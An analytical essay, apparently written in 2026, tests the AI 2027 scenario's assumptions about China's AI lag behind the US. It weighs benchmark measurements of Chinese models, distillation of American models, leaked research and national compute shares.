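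The progress of the other American companies in the scenario suggests that leaks would not fully substitute for the theft. In July 2027 these companies release AIs that approach the automated coder OpenBrain had in January, which puts them about six months behind. *AI 2027* mentions no theft of weights by any of them. Some have about as much compute as China's national project. For the end of 2027, Dean projects 12% of the world's AI compute for Chinese work on advanced AI, 16% for Google's, 12% for xAI's and 11% for Anthropic's.

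They also have access to leaks. According to the AI Futures Project, AI companies constantly take one another's algorithmic advances, often by hiring researchers and asking them what they know. In the scenario, OpenBrain's employees live with people from other AI companies. Even so, these companies follow something like case C.

The comparison is imperfect because the American companies may have better models in-house than they release, which would make their actual lag shorter. DeepCent also has advantages they lack, including state spies inside OpenBrain and the pooled work of China's best researchers. Without the theft, a lag of four to six months in August 2027 therefore seems more consistent with the rest of AI 2027 than case B's 2.8 months.

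## How close has China come without a known weight theft?

The estimates for 2027 start with China six months behind, and AI 2027 has been fairly accurate on that point. Throughout 2026, the best Chinese models that outsiders could test did about as well as American models released four to eight months earlier. No government or company has publicly confirmed that China reached this level by stealing the weights of a leading American model.

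### Measurements of the lag

The longest record of the gap between US and Chinese models comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It finds that every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months.

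Epoch also compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights are not released. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) covers January to May 2026. The best open models in that period were Chinese and the leading closed ones were American, so the comparison is close to one between the two countries, though it leaves out closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max. The four-month estimate uses a lenient test of when an open model has caught up, and a stricter test gives six months.

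The index scores support the longer figure. The average gap was 8 points, about the distance from OpenAI's GPT-5 to its GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months to cover. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6 in Epoch AI's table, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Kimi therefore matched the American level of somewhere between five and eight and a half months earlier. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models in steps rather than along a smooth curve, which makes any lag counted this way imprecise. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which includes GPT-5.5's score.

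The US government does its own testing at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026 the centre ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, from hacking to mathematics, and CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind. The method comes from school testing. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and finds the values that best fit the record of successes and failures under this rule:

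chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

V4 Pro performed at a level close to that of GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were about 14 times V4 Pro's.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found shorter lags in hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported results for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models released four months earlier, and V4 Pro as well as one released five months earlier. The models also attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was almost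 seven months behind on that test. AISI has fewer of these longer exercises and treats them as weaker evidence.

GLM-5.2 is a useful case because several groups tested it. Z.ai claimed that the model's coding ability fell roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, two recent models from the American company Anthropic. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) placed it further back. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gave a third estimate, based on a composite index from the company Artificial Analysis.

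| Test of GLM-5.2 (released 16 June 2026) | American models it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim about coding | Between Opus 4.7 (April 2026) and Opus 4.8 | Two months or less |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Four months |
| All hacking benchmarks (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Four months |
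| All fields together (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | Six months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under seven months |

Results from autumn 2026 are at the longer end of this range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly (September) and a lag of six to seven months in hacking for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 (October). The careers charity 80,000 Hours gives six and a half months "across dozens of AI tests", but that figure may be based on Epoch's index, so it should not count as separate confirmation.

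Two other autumn figures are harder to use because they measure gaps in scores rather than in months. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the Chinese gap at a record low of 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. The analyst compared scores on one benchmark, LiveBench, where a DeepSeek model had 81.1 and the best Anthropic model 83.4. Converting that 2.3-point gap into months requires knowing how long American models took to gain those points. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported scores of 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, a gap of 28%. The lag of up to nine months in the headline is a prediction.

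### Comparison with the forecast

In AI 2027, DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026. CAISI also found GLM-5.2, a model released that June, to be six months behind overall. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the US lead at six to nine months in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*.

The forecast deserves some credit for this, but the test was fairly easy. Epoch puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months, so a forecaster who assumed no change would have done nearly as well.

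The benchmarks also do not measure how much a model speeds up AI research, which matters most in the scenario. PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, is probably one of the closer substitutes. GLM-5.2 scored 42% and V4 Pro 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6 and 80% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 came out four months before GLM-5.2 and still scored well above it, so the lag in this kind of work was longer than four months.

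### Why the tests may be wrong

Public tests could make China look closer to the US than it is, because American companies hold models back. Axios reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Chinese models also do better on well-known tests than on unfamiliar ones. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, compared with eight months on CAISI's suite. DeepSeek's technical paper gave a larger gap than its reported scores suggest, three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private benchmarks more widely and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

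A developer may tune a model to well-known benchmarks or train it on similar questions. Distillation could have a similar effect if a model learns to reproduce another's answers to common kinds of question without learning to handle unusual ones. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark (2026) suspected tuning in Moonshot's Kimi K3, which had excellent scores but seemed brittle. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor of Moonshot.

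CAISI, too, belongs to one of the two rival governments. But it settled on its benchmarks before it saw the results, and its estimate that GLM-5.2 lags by four months in hacking matches the British estimate, so a strong bias is unlikely.

Other errors make Chinese models look weaker than they are. Testers who want to keep their questions private often run these models through outside hosting companies, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this by running the models on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' results. Leaving out a prompt that Z.ai recommends also lowered GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5–10%. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the Chinese models because it did not look for the settings that suit them best.

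China may secretly have better models. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that this was "quite possible", but he offered no evidence. Chinese companies have reason to publish quickly because they compete for users with one another and with richer American companies. A state project might not have the same reason. The evidence that tests overstate Chinese models' abilities is stronger than the evidence that tests understate them. If the half-year estimate of China's lag is wrong, it is more likely too short than too long.

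### What Chinese companies developed themselves

Chinese companies reach this level with far less computing. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. That is about an eleventh of its estimate for GPT-5, which scores less than two points higher on the index. Epoch calls the GPT-5 figure speculative, and Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months later, when developers knew more about training efficiently. Even so, the difference is large enough to need a further explanation, such as distillation or Chinese engineering.

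Much of the engineering is public. The leading Chinese models use a "mixture of experts", an older idea in which only a small part of the network works on each token (a word or piece of a word). Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, for instance, uses 22 billion of its 235 billion weights at a time. DeepSeek made several additions:

- **Latent attention.** To look back at earlier text, a model normally stores long lists of numbers for every token. DeepSeek's V2 (2024) stores a short compressed list and works out the rest from it. DeepSeek reported that this cut the memory needed for the store by 93% compared with its previous large model.
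- **Low-precision training.** For V3 (2024), DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, half the usual length, which saves time and memory.
- **Group-based rewards.** When companies train a model by rewarding good answers, they often use a second large model to judge how well the first should be expected to do. DeepSeek dropped the second model. Its method samples several answers to one question and rewards each according to how far it beats the group's average.
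- **Sparse attention.** In V3.2 (2025), a small component first picks out the earlier tokens that look relevant, and the main model attends only to those. This makes long documents much cheaper to process.

Moonshot adapted Muon, a training algorithm from the American researcher Keller Jordan and colleagues, to large models and reported about twice the efficiency of the standard method. For Kimi K2 (2025), which has a trillion weights, it added a step that limits attention values when they grow too large, and trained the model without the sudden instabilities that can ruin a run. Z.ai built slime, a training system that uses some chips to run a model on long practice tasks while others update its weights, so fewer chips sit idle. Its GLM-5 also uses DeepSeek's sparse attention.

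These methods show that Chinese researchers can improve on published work. They don't show how much of China's progress is its own, and some build on published American ideas. Chinese researchers also work in small teams. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* says that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and that a shortage of compute leaves Chinese researchers less free to try out ideas.

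China's progress is also spread across companies. When CAISI tested an earlier Kimi model in late 2025, it noted that a growing number of Chinese developers were working at the country's frontier. In April 2026, the best models from Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai were within two points of one another on Epoch's index. A company with a stolen American model would probably have pulled ahead of the others, unless it shared the model.

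### The public record on theft

In the best-known criminal case involving AI secrets, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, in March 2024 with copying confidential files while secretly working with Chinese companies. The files described the chips and software of Google's AI data centres, and prosecutors did not accuse him of taking a model's weights.

Companies do not always report break-ins, however. In July 2024 the *New York Times* revealed that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from staff discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and the company believed he had no ties to a foreign government. OpenAI had told its employees but not the public. If an incident like this can stay private for more than a year, a lack of news about thefts in 2026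 is only weak evidence that none took place. A government that had discovered a theft might also keep quiet to protect its sources.

The test results are somewhat better evidence. A company with the weights of the newest American model and the chips to run it could match that model almost at once, but the shortest Chinese lag Epoch has recorded is four months. The leading Chinese models also have published weights and designs that outsiders can examine, so it is unlikely that any of them is a renamed American model. China could still have kept a theft hidden, or used a stolen model only to produce training data for a Chinese one.

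### From six months to two

China has therefore stayed about half a year behind with no known theft of weights. If a six-month gap counts as a close race, the race can be close without the theft. But in AI 2027, opponents of a pause base their argument on a US lead of two months, and none of the independent measurements cited here has found a lead that short.

The 2026 results do not show the lag shrinking steadily towards two months. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten for models from most of 2025, but Epoch's estimate of the lag for open models grew from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap that widens and narrows in cycles, with open models catching up faster in each one.

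American models then made an unusually large jump in hacking ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warned that its earlier result could not predict whether open models would make the same jump. Kimi K3, released three months later, had not. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In tests on 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so about 20 times. Kimi K3 still did better than GLM-5.2, released only a month earlier.

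The lag could also grow if American companies gain more from using their own models in research, as CFR suggests may already be happening. The record up to late 2026 cannot show whether Chinese research would speed up as well, because AI sped up research much less in that period than AI 2027 expects it to by summer 2027.

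## Could distillation or leaked research replace stolen weights?

DeepCent would need another source of about 20 ordinary months of progress between March and August 2027 to maintain half of OpenBrain's pace without Agent-2. It could distil American models, which means training its own models on their answers, or keep collecting OpenBrain's research secrets. Chinese companies already distil American models on a large scale, but researchers disagree about how much the companies gain.

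### How a student model learns from a teacher

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, calls the two models involved the "teacher" and the "student". The student's developer gathers a large set of tasks, such as math problems or coding requests, and has the teacher solve them, preferably showing its working. The developer discards the wrong solutions and trains the student to predict the text of the remaining ones one token at a time, just as it first learned from ordinary writing. Training adjusts the student's weights until it tends to solve such problems the teacher's way, for instance by splitting a problem into cases or checking a result before giving it.

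Distillation originally meant training a student model on the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives one word a 90% chance and another 8%, the student learns that the second word is a near miss. A customer who receives only the finished answer never sees these probabilities, so Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls the current use of "distillation" inaccurate. Someone who stole the weights could calculate every probability, and so could also distil the model better than a customer could.

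Stolen weights also contain everything the model can do, including abilities nobody has thought to test, while distillation transfers only what appears in the collected answers. Distillation works well for skills like mathematics, which show up in written solutions that a developer can check. Broad factual knowledge is harder to transfer. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tasks that need a lot of recall.

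The student's size matters too. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and four versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 as students. AIME and MATH contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains advanced science questions.

| Model | Weights in use per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
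| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest model distilled from R1 comes within three points of it on MATH but is nine points behind on GPQA. The smallest solves fewer than a third of the AIME problems. DeepSeek trained these models on about 800,000 examples, or four billion tokens by Epoch AI's count. In an earlier experiment with much less data, raising the amount of imitation data from 25 million to 150 million tokens hardly improved a model with 13 billion weights on tests of knowledge, coding and school mathematics. The model had mostly learned the teacher's style.

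A company that distils therefore still needs a good base model (one already trained on a large body of text) and the chips to train it further. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, argues that Chinese companies need a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, in The Straits Times, draws on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. It reports that distillation can neither reproduce all of a leading model's abilities nor remove the need for advanced computing power.

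### What American companies and agencies report

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In February 2026 the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The requests concentrated on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against set criteria, so that it could use the grades as rewards in its own training.

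Anthropic says it identified the companies from technical records, some of which led to particular DeepSeek researchers. It noticed MiniMax's requests before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

Later totals are much larger. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic says Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that in September Anthropic put the count at over 180 million messages to five Chinese firms in five months. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) cites accounts of the problem published by OpenAI and Google.

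In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made the same accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports the agencies' estimate that the campaigns had extracted billions of tokens since 2024. CNN quotes the agencies as concluding, from the campaigns' scale and sophistication, that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' model development, and CyberScoop quotes a similar sentence about their development strategy.

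China rejects the charge. Its embassy in Washington told CNN that the Americans were hyping distillation as a "deliberate attack on China's development". Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, called the accusations unfounded and attributed China's progress to self-reliance. The Straits Times reported that Chinese regulators had defended distillation as a standard technique in a July meeting with American officials, and had said they were open to acting against real cases of intellectual-property theft. The documents that Reuters reviewed also describe Chinese researchers using American models to produce training data, so the practice is hardly in doubt, though it is unclear how much it contributes.

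The number of requests is weak evidence on that question. It shows that the companies thought the answers were worth collecting, but not how good their models would have been without them. Assuming about 10,000 tokens per exchange, Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have gathered 100 billion tokens. On the same assumption, DeepSeek gathered about 1.5 billion, less than half of what it took to distil R1. Yet it released one of the leading Chinese models two months after Anthropic's report. But Anthropic could count only the requests it detected, and DeepSeek may have collected more from other companies' models.

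### How much Chinese models gain

One of the higher estimates comes from Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, who told Hindustan Times that without distillation China's lag, which the article puts at three to six months, could almost double. 80,000 Hours cites a similar estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that distillation closes roughly half of the gap and is worth as much as having four times the chips. The two estimates may rest on some of the same work, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

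The Institute's estimate fits the other numbers that 80,000 Hours gives. The United States has about 16 times China's AI compute, and researchers estimate that this difference alone would put China about 13 months behind. A 16-fold gap is four doublings, and a fourfold gain makes up two of them. If each doubling is worth about the same amount of time, that gain halves the lag to 6.5 months, the figure 80,000 Hours reports.

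That leaves no role for Chinese engineering, which seems wrong given what DeepSeek and Moonshot have achieved. Part of the explanation may be that Chinese companies publish most of their methods. Epoch AI points out that companies with plenty of compute can copy the ideas of those with little, so a published method helps both sides and does less to narrow the gap. Distillation doesn't help American companies in the same way, because they have no stronger models to distil.

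Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed severalfold, though probably not tenfold, and calls the evidence patchy. For example, the open model Olmo 3 was trained on a sixth as many tokens as the best open models of its size, but distillation was only one part of the method, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Another example is GPT-5-mini, which is probably several times smaller than GPT-5. People comparing answers from the two preferred GPT-5's only about 56% of the time.

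*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the American AI company Zyphra, argues that the effect is much smaller because distilled answers mostly give a model a starting point. The large gains come later, from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. The model has to learn from its own attempts at this stage, so another model's answers are of little use. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning without such starting examples, which worked but was less efficient. If American companies cut off access, Chinese companies could also pay Chinese experts to write out solutions, as American companies pay theirs.

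The Zyphra researcher has direct experience, since Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs, but the argument separates distillation too sharply from a company's own reinforcement learning. According to the same post, the hard parts of reinforcement learning include finding varied tasks and grading attempts reliably. A strong teacher model can help with both. DeepSeek used Claude as a grader, and Anthropic says that some requests aimed to produce tens of thousands of practice tasks. Without this help, a company could still train its models, but it would need another source of tasks and grading as well as answers.

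Some companies also gain more from distillation than others. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the likely impact of the three campaigns in Anthropic's February account "very mixed". Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent companies distil because they lack good data, while those inside large technology groups can use data from the rest of the business. Part of its evidence was that Anthropic had not accused any of the large groups, a point weakened by later accusations against Alibaba. ByteDance may be a better example. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. One reported reason was that distillation can at best keep closing the gap and makes it hard to overtake anyone. This limit matters less to DeepCent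 in AI 2027, because the race can be close without DeepCent overtaking OpenBrain.

American countermeasures may soon provide better evidence. Anthropic told Hindustan Times that new defences had cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it warned that the effect might not last. If it lasts, China's lag should grow noticeably over the next few generations of models if Khan is right, but barely change if the Zyphra researcher is. For now, the most reasonable estimate seems to be that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, which agrees with both the experiments and the size of China's chip shortage.

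### Why a customer cannot distil Agent-2

These estimates all concern models that people outside the company can use, but OpenBrain never releases Agent-2. Distillation can replace stealing a model's weights only if the developer has deployed the model. Real companies also hold models back, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's best public models in the spring of 2027 still belong to the Agent-1 generation. DeepCent's next good teacher is the cheaper version of Agent-3 that OpenBrain releases in July, four months after building Agent-3 itself. The lag of a company that relies on copying public models is then:

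lag = months the leader holds the model back + months the follower needs to collect answers and train

MiniMax's switch within 24 hours suggests that DeepCent could start collecting outputs almost at once. If training takes another one to three months, DeepCent has its copy five to seven months after OpenBrain had Agent-3. That estimate is generous, because the copy would be weaker than the model it was trained on, which was already a cheaper version of Agent-3. AI Under Heaven also observes that Chinese equivalents in 2026 tended to appear four to six months after the American models they resembled. With that delay, DeepCent's lag would be eight to ten months.

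Relying on distillation might also leave DeepCent worse off than the four-case calculation assumed. If DeepCent is only six months behind in early 2027 partly because it has been learning from OpenBrain's public models, it loses some of that help when OpenBrain stops releasing its best ones. Its research would slow just as OpenBrain's sped up, making the half-speed case, with a lag of 8.5 months by the end of August, more plausible.

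Soon after AI 2027 was released, a reader who had commented on it before release raised a counterargument. A model like Agent-2 is a base model plus the skills added by reinforcement learning. If most of the value lies in those added skills, a thief doesn't need the whole file. DeepCent could give its own base model many of them by training it on a large enough collection of Agent-2's solutions. The four billion tokens that DeepSeek used to distil R1 would take up about 16 gigabytes at four bytes each, while the Agent-2 file is more than 150 times as large. Dean's *Security Forecast* does not consider this possibility.

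This would also be a theft, though not of weights, because someone would have to take the solutions from inside OpenBrain. A counterfactual that removes only the stolen weights does not rule it out. Taking the solutions would be a much closer substitute for stealing the weights than distilling a public model, because DeepCent would not have to wait for a release.

How close DeepCent could get to Agent-2 by training on its solutions depends on where Agent-2's abilities come from. AI 2027 seems to assume very large base models, which would make the solutions alone worth less. The reader who raised the argument was unsure which way AI development would go, but it has since moved towards reinforcement learning. According to Hindustan Times, American companies now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. That share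 doesn't show how much of a model's ability comes from those techniques, though. And Agent-2's most valuable skill is research, where solutions are long and nobody has an answer key to filter out the bad ones. The results for R1's students, which were better in mathematics than in science, suggest that DeepCent would get a useful part of Agent-2's abilities this way but miss much of the rest.

### What a spy can pass on

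Leaks of algorithmic secrets don't depend on OpenBrain's release policy. Dean considers these secrets significantly harder to protect than weights because a much smaller leak matters, hence his comparison of one kilobyte with two terabytes a month. He counts a company's secrets as secure against an attacker if no more than one kilobyte (about 170 words of English) leaks out of the ten most important kilobytes of the past month's findings. He thinks that in early 2025 a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might have been enough to obtain something important.

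In Dean's forecast, security improves later for secrets than for weights. In 2027 OpenBrain cuts the number of employees with access to important secrets from about 2,000 to 200 and then to about 100. One Chinese spy remains among the 200 and loses access in August. He doesn't expect the company to be able to keep its secrets from a determined state until some time in 2028.

He attributes these cuts partly to the theft and partly to AIs taking over more of the research. Without the theft, OpenBrain would probably have let more people keep their access for longer, and China might have kept several informants into the summer. Stealing the weights therefore partly cuts off the leaked research that could have replaced them.

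A short message can save a follower a lot of effort, because most research goes into finding out what works. Epoch AI gives two examples from public research. A small academic team that knew only the broad design of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, built a similar program within seven months. The team's program scored 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90% for the original. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several companies followed within months, sometimes with several times less compute. Epoch AI has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic needed only two weeks.

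Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that copying ideas can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Ideas spread in both directions, and even a company that understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so they still need to experiment despite what they can learn from others.

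The first of these objections is weaker in AI 2027, where the leaks mostly run one way and China's spy can report details that no published paper would contain. The three months of training remain a problem, because if DeepCent needed that long to use what it learned, even a complete monthly record of OpenBrain's findings would leave it at least three months behind, unless its own research helped it catch up.

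### Which route could sustain half the pace

The scenario's numbers give a rough estimate of how much outside help DeepCent was getting before the theft. Like the earlier estimates, the table assumes that DeepCent gets half as much progress from a model of a given quality as OpenBrain did. Outside help combines leaks and distillation and is measured in ordinary months of progress per calendar month.

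| Period and outcome | DeepCent's total progress | Own research | Outside help needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2026, lag stays at six months | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| March–August 2027, lag stays at six months | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| March–August 2027, half of OpenBrain's pace | 4.8 | 1.5 | 3.3 |

DeepCent would need somewhat more help in 2027 than it had in 2026 to hold its lag at six months, and more than four times as much to work at half of OpenBrain's pace. In December 2026 it has about 20 informants inside OpenBrain and is still six months behind, so good spying alone has not been closing the gap.

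But OpenBrain also discovers much more in 2027. Outside help of 0.75 a month equals about 40% of OpenBrain's own progress in the second half of 2026, and 3.3 a month equals about 35% from March to August 2027. Leaked research could sustain half the pace if spies can pass on the same share of the findings however fast they arrive, but not if the limit is how many new ideas DeepCent can test and build into its models each month.

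Even 25 times as many important findings would still fit in a small file, so spies would have little trouble with the volume of information. But of the 57 ordinary months of progress that OpenBrain makes from March to August, 45 come after 1 June, including 25 in August alone. DeepCent would have little time to use the later findings by the end of August, and OpenBrain's AIs would be producing them faster than one employee could follow.

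Of the two routes, only leaked research could plausibly sustain half of OpenBrain's pace, and it would require well-placed informants through the summer and a way to put new ideas to use in less than three months. Distilling public models could not, because OpenBrain keeps each model to itself for too long. A stolen collection of Agent-2's solutions, combined with the leaks, would come closest to replacing the weights. With leaks alone, a lag of three to six months by the end of August seems more likely than the 2.8 months in the half-pace case. China would still be close enough to worry Washington, but OpenBrain could pause for longer before losing its lead.

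## How much could China gain from stolen weights with less compute?

Stolen weights, like leaked research, are of little use without chips. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent has 10% of the world's AI compute in August 2027, while OpenBrain has 20% and all American companies together have 70%. *AI 2027* gives DeepCent's shortage of compute as the main reason it works at half OpenBrain's pace. A stolen model removes only some of the need for compute.

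### What the stolen file saves

Dean forecasts that in the third quarter of 2027, OpenBrain will use 22% of its compute for training runs, another 22% to generate practice data for them, 28% for experiments and 6% to run AI researchers. Most of the rest will serve customers.

A thief doesn't have to repeat the training, data generation and experiments that produced the stolen model, but they still need their own chips to run copies of it, do new experiments and train it further. Dean estimates that Agent-2's training takes about 2 × 10^28 arithmetic operations over roughly a year, with another 10^28 each for Agent-3 and Agent-4.

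DeepCent could have done the first of these runs itself, but slowly. Dean gives OpenBrain the equivalent of 12 million Nvidia H100 chips in the third quarter of 2027, enough for about 10^28 operations a month. With half as many chips, DeepCent could repeat Agent-2's training in four months if it did nothing else. If it used 36% of its compute for training, as OpenBrain did during that run, it would need about 11 months. A later run could use better methods and need less compute, so these figures somewhat overstate how much time the theft saved.

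### Copies and experiments

In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project argues that compute decides the race, even if China ends up with two to four times as much research talent. The argument relies on a thought experiment from the forecast's model of AI research, in which a company gets a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best humans, but no more chips. Its research goes only about 25 times faster because the researchers have too little compute to test their ideas. The essay also points out that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour.

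That example is less persuasive about small differences in talent. If the speed of progress is proportional to a fixed power of the number of researchers, a 25-fold speed-up from a thousand times as many researchers implies a power of about 0.47. Four times as many researchers would then work 1.9 times as fast, which is not negligible. This estimate is somewhat high because the researchers in the example are also better, which accounts for part of the speed-up.

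A stolen model is useful to DeepCent largely because its copies can do research, so the number of copies DeepCent can run matters. In June 2027 OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies of Agent-3 on 6% of its compute and uses 25% for experiments. The table shows what a rival could do with less compute if its model needed the same compute per copy. The last row uses Dean's figures for the third quarter.

| | OpenBrain | Half the compute | A tenth of the compute |
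|---|---|---|---|
| Copies on 6% of own compute | 250,000 | 125,000 | 25,000 |
| Share of own compute needed for 250,000 copies | 6% | 12% | 60% |
| Share of own compute needed to match OpenBrain's experiments | 25% | 50% | Impossible |
| Time to repeat Agent-2's training with every chip | 2 months | 4 months | 20 months |

With half of OpenBrain's compute, DeepCent can run as many copies as OpenBrain by using another 6% of its chips for them. Matching OpenBrain's experiments would take half of DeepCent's total compute. OpenBrain could also run more copies, but Dean keeps their share of its compute at 6% throughout 2027 because additional copies would have too few chips for their experiments.

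In the scenario, extra copies seem to add little to research speed. In March, OpenBrain's AIs do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed. That equals 1.5 million coders, or 500 times the company's roughly 3,000 employees, but algorithmic research goes only four times as fast. If research speed grows as a fixed power of the number of coders, half as many copies would make research 3.4 times as fast, and a tenth as many would make it 2.4 times as fast.

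A company with a tenth of the copies would therefore keep about 60% of its speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a research team with a tenth of the compute would keep 40%. The corresponding figures for half the copies and half the compute are 86% and 76%. If the two losses multiply, a rival with the same model and half of OpenBrain's compute would work at about 65% of its pace, and one with a tenth would work at about 24%. The second rival would gain almost no speed overall, because a quarter of a fourfold speed-up is about the pace of OpenBrain's staff without AI. These estimates are crude, but they make half the pace look plausible for DeepCent, whose model is also older than OpenBrain's.

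### China's share of the world's compute

The scenario's two-to-one ratio compares single projects. National ratios are much larger, and published estimates of them vary widely.

The AI Futures Project's essay puts the US share of advanced AI chips in 2024 at about 75% and China's at 15%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the American advantage at roughly tenfold, but its chart shows 77% against 12%, or about six to one.

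| Source | What the estimate describes | US to China |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Advanced AI chips in 2024 | 5 to 1 |
| RAND | Total compute capacity | 6 to 1 in the chart, 10 to 1 in the text |
| Epoch AI | Where compute since 2022 ended up | 7 to 1 |
| Study cited by Anthropic | Future compute if the US tightens its controls | 11 to 1 |
| 80,000 Hours | AI computing power in 2026 | 16 to 1 |

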